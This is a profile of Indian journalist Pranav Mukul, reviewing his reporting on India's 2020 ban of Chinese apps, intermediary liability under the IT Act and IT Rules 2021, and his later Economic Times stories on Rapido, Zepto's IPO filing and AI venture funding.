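# Pranav Mukul: technology reporting at The Indian Express and The Economic Times

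## Technology policy reporting at The Indian Express

Pranav Mukul is an Indian journalist who covered technology policy for The Indian Express, a national English-language daily, and later technology companies for ETtech, the technology and startup section of the business newspaper The Economic Times. His training, first job, job titles at The Indian Express and years there are undocumented. Only one of his Indian Express articles has a confirmed byline, a long July 2020 piece on Chinese technology in India that he wrote with three colleagues. No confirmed article by him covers the later disputes over Twitter, WhatsApp and X, which were part of the same beat.

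### Who makes technology policy in India

Most decisions on that beat come from three public bodies. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) writes the rules for online platforms and orders websites and apps to be blocked, mainly under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Digital India (2026), the government's digital programme, describes that Act and the IT Rules 2021, which MeitY issued under it, as the framework for unlawful content online. MeitY also promotes manufacturing, and in March 2026 it approved 29 proposals under a scheme for electronic components, on top of 46 earlier applications for Rs 54,567 crore (a crore is ten million). A phone maker that also runs apps may therefore need MeitY's approval for a factory and have to follow its rules for the apps.

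The Department of Telecommunications (DoT) licenses telecom operators and assigns spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry calls and data. It also promotes technical standards and research and administers telecom laws such as the Indian Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1933, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025).

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) advises the DoT on licences and spectrum, and the government can depart from that advice. TRAI also makes binding rules on tariffs and quality of service. Its spectrum advice is technical, but it affects a good deal of money and power because public bodies and companies compete for the same frequencies. In February 2026, TRAI (2026) recommended a timetable for moving 687 MHz of spectrum from existing users to mobile services, with one block of 300 MHz due immediately and another by the end of 2030. Under the recommendations,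 the Department of Space would keep protection for its satellite links at certain locations, and a further band would go to satellite services instead of 5G. Indian Railways had also asked for more spectrum.

### Section 69A and the ban on 59 Chinese apps

MeitY's most drastic power comes from Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government order any agency or intermediary to block public access to online material. In Indian law, an intermediary is a service that carries or hosts other people's content, such as a social network or a messaging app. The government may use the power only to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states or public order, or to prevent incitement to certain serious offences, and not to protect users' privacy.

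Blocking rules from 2009 set out the procedure. A ministry, a state government or another authorised agency first examines a complaint and sends a request to a designated officer in MeitY. That officer tries to identify whoever posted or hosts the material and gives them at least 48 hours to reply. The officer then chairs a committee that examines the request. Its other members come from the ministries of law, home affairs, and information and broadcasting, and from CERT-In, the national agency for computer security incidents. If the committee recommends blocking, MeitY's secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, must approve the order before it goes out. Disobeying the order carries a penalty of up to seven years in prison.

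In an emergency, the secretary can issue an interim order without a hearing, and the designated officer must bring the case to the committee within 48 hours. The rules also require officials to keep requests and orders secret, so the public depends on press releases, the companies concerned and reporters to learn about them.

MeitY used the emergency procedure on 29 June 2020, during a military standoff with China on the Himalayan border. Its interim order blocked 59 apps, including the video app TikTok, the messaging service WeChat, UC Browser and the document scanner CamScanner. According to the law firm Linklaters' commentary *India Chinese apps banned as border tensions rise*, the press release did not expressly mention China, but all the listed apps appeared to be wholly Chinese-owned. MeitY cited complaints that some apps were stealing users' data and sending it to servers abroad. Data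 theft alone is not a ground for blocking, so the ministry argued that the practice "ultimately impinges upon the sovereignty and integrity of India".

The Madras High Court banned TikTok in 2019 but lifted the ban after a few days. The 2020 order was much broader, and it raised the question of how so many Chinese apps had ended up on Indian readers' phones.

Mukul's confirmed article is about how Chinese apps won over India. A summary on the news portal Rediff, *How Chinese apps won over India* (6 July 2020), credits the piece to Mukul, Karishma Mehrotra, Aashish Aryan and Sandeep Singh of The Indian Express. The joint byline does not show who reported which part.

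Mukul, Mehrotra and colleagues began with a 29-year-old car washer in Valsad, Gujarat. He lost his work in the pandemic, posted dance videos on TikTok from a phone with a broken screen, and reached seven million followers in just over three months. TikTok had more than 120 million active users in India at the time. The reporters cited an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that almost one in three Indian smartphone users had at least one of the 59 apps.

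The apps were, on their account, a late stage of a longer expansion that started with hardware. Xiaomi began selling phones in India in July 2014, and Oppo, Vivo and other Chinese brands followed. The influx of Chinese companies peaked in 2016, when the operator Reliance Jio launched its cheap data packages. By 2019 Chinese makers accounted for 114 million of the 158 million smartphones shipped to India, or 72%. Software came next, with Chinese companies making 18 of the 100 most downloaded apps in India in 2017 and 44 a year later. More than half of India's 30 unicorns, startups worth at least $1 billion, also had major Chinese investors, and the e-commerce group Alibaba was the largest investor in the payment app Paytm. Some of the phone makers also lent money to their customers.

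Local assembly had not ended India's dependence on China. The government issued a phased manufacturing plan in April 2017 to raise domestic production of phones, and dozens of Chinese companies and their contractors set up plants in response to such efforts. But the plants mostly assembled imported parts. Circuit boards, memory and processors, which make up much of a phone's value, still came from abroad, often from China.

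The article relied on market research, published policy papers and interviews, and it disclosed no secret documents and quoted no unnamed officials. The interviewees included Dev Lewis, a researcher of India-China technology relations; Arun Mohan Sukumar, a doctoral student of international rule-making in cyberspace; and an Indian product strategist who had worked in Beijing for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and asked for anonymity. The figures are easy to attribute as a result, but one date looks like a mistake. The reporters cited a MeitY electronics policy "of 2017" for an import total covering the fiscal year that ended in March 2018.

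Their evidence is weaker on why the Chinese companies came. The reporters wrote that the expansion had "more than a little push from the Chinese establishment", and cited Beijing's strategy papers, such as the 2015 Digital Silk Road policy, which aimed at 65 countries. Those papers show what the Chinese government wanted, but not that it influenced any particular company. The people in the article who had seen the companies from inside described more commercial motives. Lewis recalled a job interview in 2016 with the founder of NewsDog, a news app built for India, who had missed the boom in China and saw India as the only other market like it. The former ByteDance employee said that such companies saw themselves as global, not Chinese.

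The article was sceptical of MeitY's explanation for the ban. The ministry cited concerns about data, and experts told the reporters that China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws could force companies to hand data over. But the order did not cover Xiaomi's and Realme's payment and lending apps, which handled far more sensitive financial information. Mukul and colleagues took this as a sign that the ban might be "pure signalling", a bargaining chip in the border dispute. The omission weakens the official explanation, since a ministry concerned mainly with data would have had good reason to start with those apps. It doesn't disprove it, however, because an emergency order need not be complete and the government could add more apps later.

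By 2024, India had banned hundreds of Chinese apps, restricted Chinese investment in Indian companies and required telecom infrastructure to come from "trusted sources", according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation. The telecom requirement bears on a point the reporters had left open in 2020, when Australia, Japan and the United States had excluded the equipment maker Huawei from their 5G networks and India had not. In the article, Sukumar had called the 2020 ban a "stopgap measure", a forecast that did not hold up well. Later scholarship suggests he was right about the motive. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a review of two decades of economic ties that covers internet applications, describes India's measures after the Chinese incursions of May 2020 as retaliatory.

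### Safe harbour and the IT Rules 2021

A blocking order removes a service from the country or takes down particular material. Section 79 of the same Act matters more to the platforms that stay. It gives intermediaries safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what their users post. ThePrint, an Indian news site, traces the need for it to the Bazee.com case of 2004. A user had listed a pornographic clip for sale on the auction site, and, according to the legal organisation SFLC.in, police arrested the site's chief executive, Avnish Bajaj.

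A platform keeps this protection only if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter its content. It must also exercise due diligence and follow the guidelines the central government prescribes. It loses the protection if it has conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act, or if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material and fails to remove it.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" narrowly. According to The Quint's *No, Centre Can't Unilaterally Take Away Twitter's Legal Protection*, a platform can gain such knowledge only from an executive order or a court notice. If any emailed complaint counted, a company would have to judge the legality of every post that anyone complained about, and deleting would nearly always be the safe choice.

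In February 2021, the government issued the IT Rules 2021, which added to the guidelines that platforms must follow. They replaced a 2011 set that had not specifically defined social media. According to *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, the new definition covers any intermediary that primarily enables users to interact online and to upload and share content. The rules impose heavier duties on "significant" social media intermediaries, those with more than five million registered users in India. *Understanding misinformation in India* (2022) notes that the government can also impose these duties on a smaller platform if it sees a material risk to the sovereignty or integrity of India.

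A significant platform must have a physical address in India and appoint three officers who live there. The chief compliance officer is responsible for the company's compliance with the Act and the Rules, and can face personal liability. A nodal officer deals with the police at any hour, and a grievance officer handles users' complaints. The residence requirement gives the state someone within its jurisdiction to hold responsible, even when a foreign company runs its service from California. Supporters can fairly call that ordinary accountability. After Bajaj's arrest, a company might also understandably hesitate to put an employee in the post.

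*Understanding misinformation in India* raises a different objection, that the Rules push platforms to actively monitor content and so weaken the safe harbour they had under the 2011 guidelines. The objection has some merit, since Section 79 originally protected platforms that left users' content alone, and a company that must police posts to keep that protection is in a harder position.

Rule 4(2) also requires significant platforms that mainly provide messaging to be able to identify the first originator of a message, a duty that has proved the hardest to reconcile with how these services work. A court can demand the identification or, as the digital rights group EFF points out, the government can do so through a decryption request. The Rules allow such demands only for serious offences and only where no less intrusive method would do. Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) names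 WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage among the services the rule covers.

These services use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message and the company in between cannot. Grover, Rajwade and Katira (2021), in *The Ministry and the Trace*, examined three ways in which a provider might comply:

- It could drop end-to-end encryption. It could then search messages for the first copy, but so could anyone who broke into its systems or compelled its staff.
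- It could keep a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the text, together with the sender's identity. When police produced a message, the company would calculate its fingerprint and look for the earliest match. Changing a single character yields a different fingerprint, so a careful offender could escape the search while ordinary users remained in the database.
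- It could attach the originator's identity to the message, so that the label travelled with every forward. Someone who copied the text into a new message would then appear to be its author.

Grover and colleagues concluded that all three carry serious costs to usability, security and privacy.

WhatsApp sued in the Delhi High Court on 25 May 2021, the day the duty took effect. According to the Daily Dot, its main argument was that nobody can predict which message a future order will concern, so the company would have to build a way to trace every message its users send. The rule's safeguards do not really answer this objection, because they limit who may ask for a name and in what cases, but not what a company must be able to find out about everybody before any request arrives. EFF counted two more petitions against the rule, one from Facebook and one from an individual, across the high courts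 of Delhi and Kerala.

Police in the state of Tripura later used the rule to seek the originator of a viral post with the forged signature of the chief minister, Manik Saha, and a court in Agartala granted their request. Experts told Agrawal, who wrote about the case in Hindustan Times, that no Indian police force had used the provision against WhatsApp before. Her examples of crimes that qualify, rape and threats to national security, are quite different from forging a signature.

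### The disputes with Twitter and X

Twitter missed the late May 2021 deadline for appointing the officers, but did not go to court over them. The dispute that followed was about who can take away safe harbour.

The dispute soon included a criminal case. On 5 June 2021 men assaulted an elderly Muslim man in Loni, near Delhi, and a video of the attack spread online. Police in Ghaziabad opened a case against Twitter, several journalists and a few politicians for sharing the video, alleging that it was meant to stir up communal unrest. SFLC.in compared the case with the arrest of Bajaj. On 16 June the minister for electronics and information technology, Ravi Shankar Prasad, said in a series of tweets that Twitter had failed to comply with the Rules. Global Voices' *Social media companies could be liable for user generated content in India* (2021) dates Twitter's loss of safe harbour to that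 day. Garg's *Due To Non-Compliance with IT Rules 2021 Twitter's Safe Harbour Immunity* (2021) reported on 7 July that MeitY had made the claim formally in an affidavit to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Twitter had lost its immunity because it had not "fully" complied.

The Quint rejected the idea that the government could withdraw the protection by itself. The outlet was hardly neutral, since it had filed its own petition against the Rules, which also regulate digital news publishers, but its legal point is sound. Safe harbour is a defence that a company raises when it is sued or prosecuted over a user's post, and the court hearing the case, not a ministry, decides whether the company met the conditions. MeitY's position has some basis, because the Rules say that a platform which breaks them cannot rely on Section 79. The minister could use tweets to give a view on whether the company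 still had the defence, and to put pressure on it, but could not decide the question. Even if a platform loses safe harbour, a prosecutor still has to prove that it committed an offence.

In a question for answer on 29 July, Members of Parliament asked whether the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had applied defined criteria in reaching its view, and what evaluation it had carried out (*Removal of Safe Harbour Immunity to Twitter*, 2021). The pressure on Twitter worked in any case, and in August the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had appointed the officers. The immediate dispute ended without a general ruling on who decides whether a platform has lost safe harbour.

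The company, now called X, was at odds with MeitY again in January 2026, this time over Grok, the chatbot on its platform. Aryan (2026) reported in Business Standard that the ministry was unhappy with X's reply about Grok's role in generating explicit images and might ask for more details. A few days later, he wrote that Grok risked being barred like any other account that generates content on X. Safe harbour under Section 79 covers other people's content, so X can claim to be only the host of Grok's images if Grok is treated as another account, but it may have no defence if Grok is its own product.

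The government also argued in 2026 that X may lose safe harbour over old posts. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 reading of the law, a post's age should matter less than whether X left it online after receiving a court order or government notice about it.

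## Startup and AI investment reporting at The Economic Times

Mukul had moved to business reporting by March 2025. His public posts from then until February 2026 tag ETtech and cover share listings, asset sales and market shares. He also posted about an Economic Times report in May 2024, but that doesn't prove he worked for the paper then. His start date, job title and whether he still works there are undocumented.

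### Paytm and Gensol

The May 2024 post was about Paytm, the payment app he had cited in his 2020 article as an example of Chinese investment. Mukul wrote that the company planned to save Rs 400–500 crore in staff costs, and referred to The Economic Times's earlier report of layoffs. The savings target makes that report more credible but doesn't show how many people would lose their jobs, since a company can also cut staff costs by leaving vacancies unfilled.

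In March 2025 he posted that two Indian companies, Gensol Engineering and Refex, had called off the sale of 2,997 electric vehicles from Gensol to Refex. Gensol was a solar company that also leased out electric cars. When a sale like this is called off, the seller keeps the vehicles and any debt it took on to buy them.

### Rapido's challenge to Uber

Mukul's September 2025 story on ride-hailing has much more data. Rapido started with bike taxis, which carry a passenger on the back of a motorcycle, and moved into cars in 2023. Infinity Compliance's *How Rapido rapidly raced to the top with bike taxis*, which appears to be a copy of the article, puts Rapido's share of India's ride-hailing market at nearly half. Much of that share came from two-wheelers and was taken from Ola, an Indian rival, but Uber was increasingly affected too.

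Rapido's lead is largest in the story's comparison of users. In July 2025 it had nearly 50 million monthly active users on Android phones, compared with 30 million for Uber. These are outside estimates from the market tracker Sensor Tower, cited in a Citi Research report.

A monthly active user is someone who uses the app at least once in a month. A person who takes one ride counts as much as a daily commuter, and a person who compares prices on both apps counts as a user of each. The figures also leave out iPhones. Android dominates in India, so this should not change the ranking, but if iPhone owners are richer and book more car rides, the comparison understates Uber's position in cars, its strongest business.

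Share of all rides is a better measure of how much people use each service, but it counts a short motorcycle trip the same as a long drive to the airport. The Economic Times put Rapido at nearly 40% of the whole market in May 2025, according to Inc42's *Uber CEO Sees Rapido ‘A Bigger Rival’ Than Ola In India*.

In cars alone the order was reversed. Mukul's story gave Uber about 50% of car rides and Rapido about 30%.

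Outlook Business' *Uber Pumps ₹3,000 Cr into India Arm as Rapido Overtakes* gives later figures that show how a company can lead the market while trailing in cars. Rapido had over 65% of rides on bikes and three-wheelers, more than 20% of car rides and about 50% of rides overall. These figures are consistent if cars make up roughly a third of all trips, because 65% of two thirds plus 20% of one third comes to 50%. They are shares of rides, and a company that specialises in cheap, short trips will probably have a smaller share of revenue.

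User numbers may still be a useful early sign. Rapido passed Uber in Android users in January 2024, when its car service was new. A year later it had only 15% of the car market, but by August 2025 it had 30%, according to industry data in Forbes India's *Making Rapido Strides* (2025). Sacra's *Rapido Overtakes Ola in MAUs* offers an explanation: people open an app most often for cheap everyday trips, and once they have that habit, the company can offer them a car in the same app. Sacra put Rapido at 74 million monthly users in early 2026, Uber at 39 million and Ola at 28 million.

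The 30% share of car rides is the least certain number in the story. The Economic Times's figure for April 2025 was 20%, so Rapido would have had to gain ten percentage points in about four months. That is possible, and one of its founders told Forbes India that it was already second in cars, with half a million rides a day, but he had an interest in saying so. A later estimate in Outlook Business is only "more than 20%", with Ola at 25–30%. Rapido's share may have fallen since, though it seems more likely that the estimates count rides differently.

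Mukul also judged that Uber's response "looks reactive", and the order of events supports him. Rapido let drivers pay a flat fee for access to the app and keep everything they earned, and Forbes India reported that this forced its competitors to do the same. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that Rapido is now a tougher competitor in India than Ola. But a company with half of all car rides could reasonably wait to see whether a rival's pricing worked before copying it, and the market shares can't show whether Uber's late response was a bad one.

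### Zepto's confidential filing

In December 2025 Mukul posted about the plans of Zepto, a quick-commerce company that delivers groceries and other small orders within minutes, to list its shares. The Economic Times first reported that Zepto was preparing to file for an initial public offering (IPO). People familiar with the matter told the paper that the offering could be worth about $1.3 billion (Rs 11,680 crore) and that Zepto wanted to list between July and September 2026, according to Vimal (2025), in *Zepto prepares confidential IPO filing to raise about Rs116.8bn*.

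Three days later, *Zepto Files Confidentially For ₹10,000 Crore India IPO In 2026* (Rahul M, 2025) relayed the paper's report that the company had filed. Shareholders had approved the listing on 23 December. Zepto planned to raise roughly Rs 10,000 crore by issuing new shares. Early investors would sell some of their own shares to make up the rest, about Rs 1,700 crore on these figures, and that money would go to them rather than to the company.

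Zepto filed for its public offering confidentially, as Swiggy, Meesho and Groww had done. Under this route, a company sends its draft documents to the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, without publishing them, and can still change the size of the offering before the public launch. Confidentiality is attractive to Zepto because its rivals Swiggy and Eternal, which are already listed, would like to see its accounts.

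Because of the secrecy, a newspaper also has to rely on unnamed people for the details, which readers can't check until the company publishes its documents. Outlook Business' *Zepto to Join Swiggy, Eternal on Bourses*, citing the news agency PTI, later confirmed the December filing and reported that the regulator had approved the IPO. The planned size was then Rs 11,000 crore and the target date was before 31 July 2026, both close to what The Economic Times's sources had said.

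### Venture capital at the AI Impact Summit

Mukul's only documented story on AI appeared on 17 February 2026. He and a colleague reported that venture capital firms planned to commit $300–500 million each to Indian AI companies.

The story came out on the second day of the India AI Impact Summit, a five-day meeting in New Delhi. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, described a programme of seven working groups on subjects including economic development and the environmental effects of AI. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, and political leaders such as the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

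The foreign companies had commercial reasons to come. According to Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026), Anthropic announced that India had become the second-largest market for its model Claude, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had 100 million weekly users there. These figures show strong demand for AI in India, but not that Indian companies will meet it.

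Some people at the summit saw a political reason to build more at home. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) that countries could rely on a trustworthy partner but should otherwise prepare a "Plan B", so that no country could use technology to dominate the rest. In 2020, Mukul and his colleagues at The Indian Express had described a similar dependence on Chinese phones and components.

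It is unclear whether the venture firms went on to commit the sums he reported. Those sums are easy to confuse with a joint pledge that 16 funds made at the summit on the day of his story. Outlook Business' *IVCA Members Commit ₹500 Cr for AI Startups* reported that the funds, which included Accel, Peak XV and Prosus, had together committed Rs 500 crore. That is about $56 million at the exchange rate in the Zepto reports, or an average of $3.5 million per fund. A $300 million commitment from a single firm would be more than five times the joint pledge.

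The pledge is still consistent with the story because the money was only for startups connected with a pitching event, where 31 young AI companies presented their products. The same funds could invest far more elsewhere.

Two larger announcements make his range plausible but don't confirm it. Peak XV had raised $1.3 billion, most of it for India, and expected to invest it over two to three years, according to *Peak XV raises $1.3B, doubles down on AI*. An AI commitment of $300–500 million would be 23–38% of that, a large but believable share for a firm that also backs financial and consumer companies. General Catalyst, an American firm, said at the summit that it planned to invest $5 billion in India over five years. Neither total was for AI alone, and both firms were describing future investments.

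AI companies that run data centres need far more capital than those that build applications on other companies' models. *India's AI Gold Rush* (Kariappa, 2026) described a $1.2 billion investment led by the private equity firm Blackstone in Neysa, which provides computing power for AI. The startups at the pitching event mostly built applications for businesses and public services. A few hundred million dollars could fund a great many such companies, but would be a modest sum for building data centres.

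The summit also covered AI governance. Its closing declaration encouraged companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency, safety research and testing in many languages, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an overview from ISAS, a South Asia research institute in Singapore. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made clear that the United States had little interest in global governance. Mukul has a background in technology policy, but no documented article or post of his discusses AI regulation, safety or risk.
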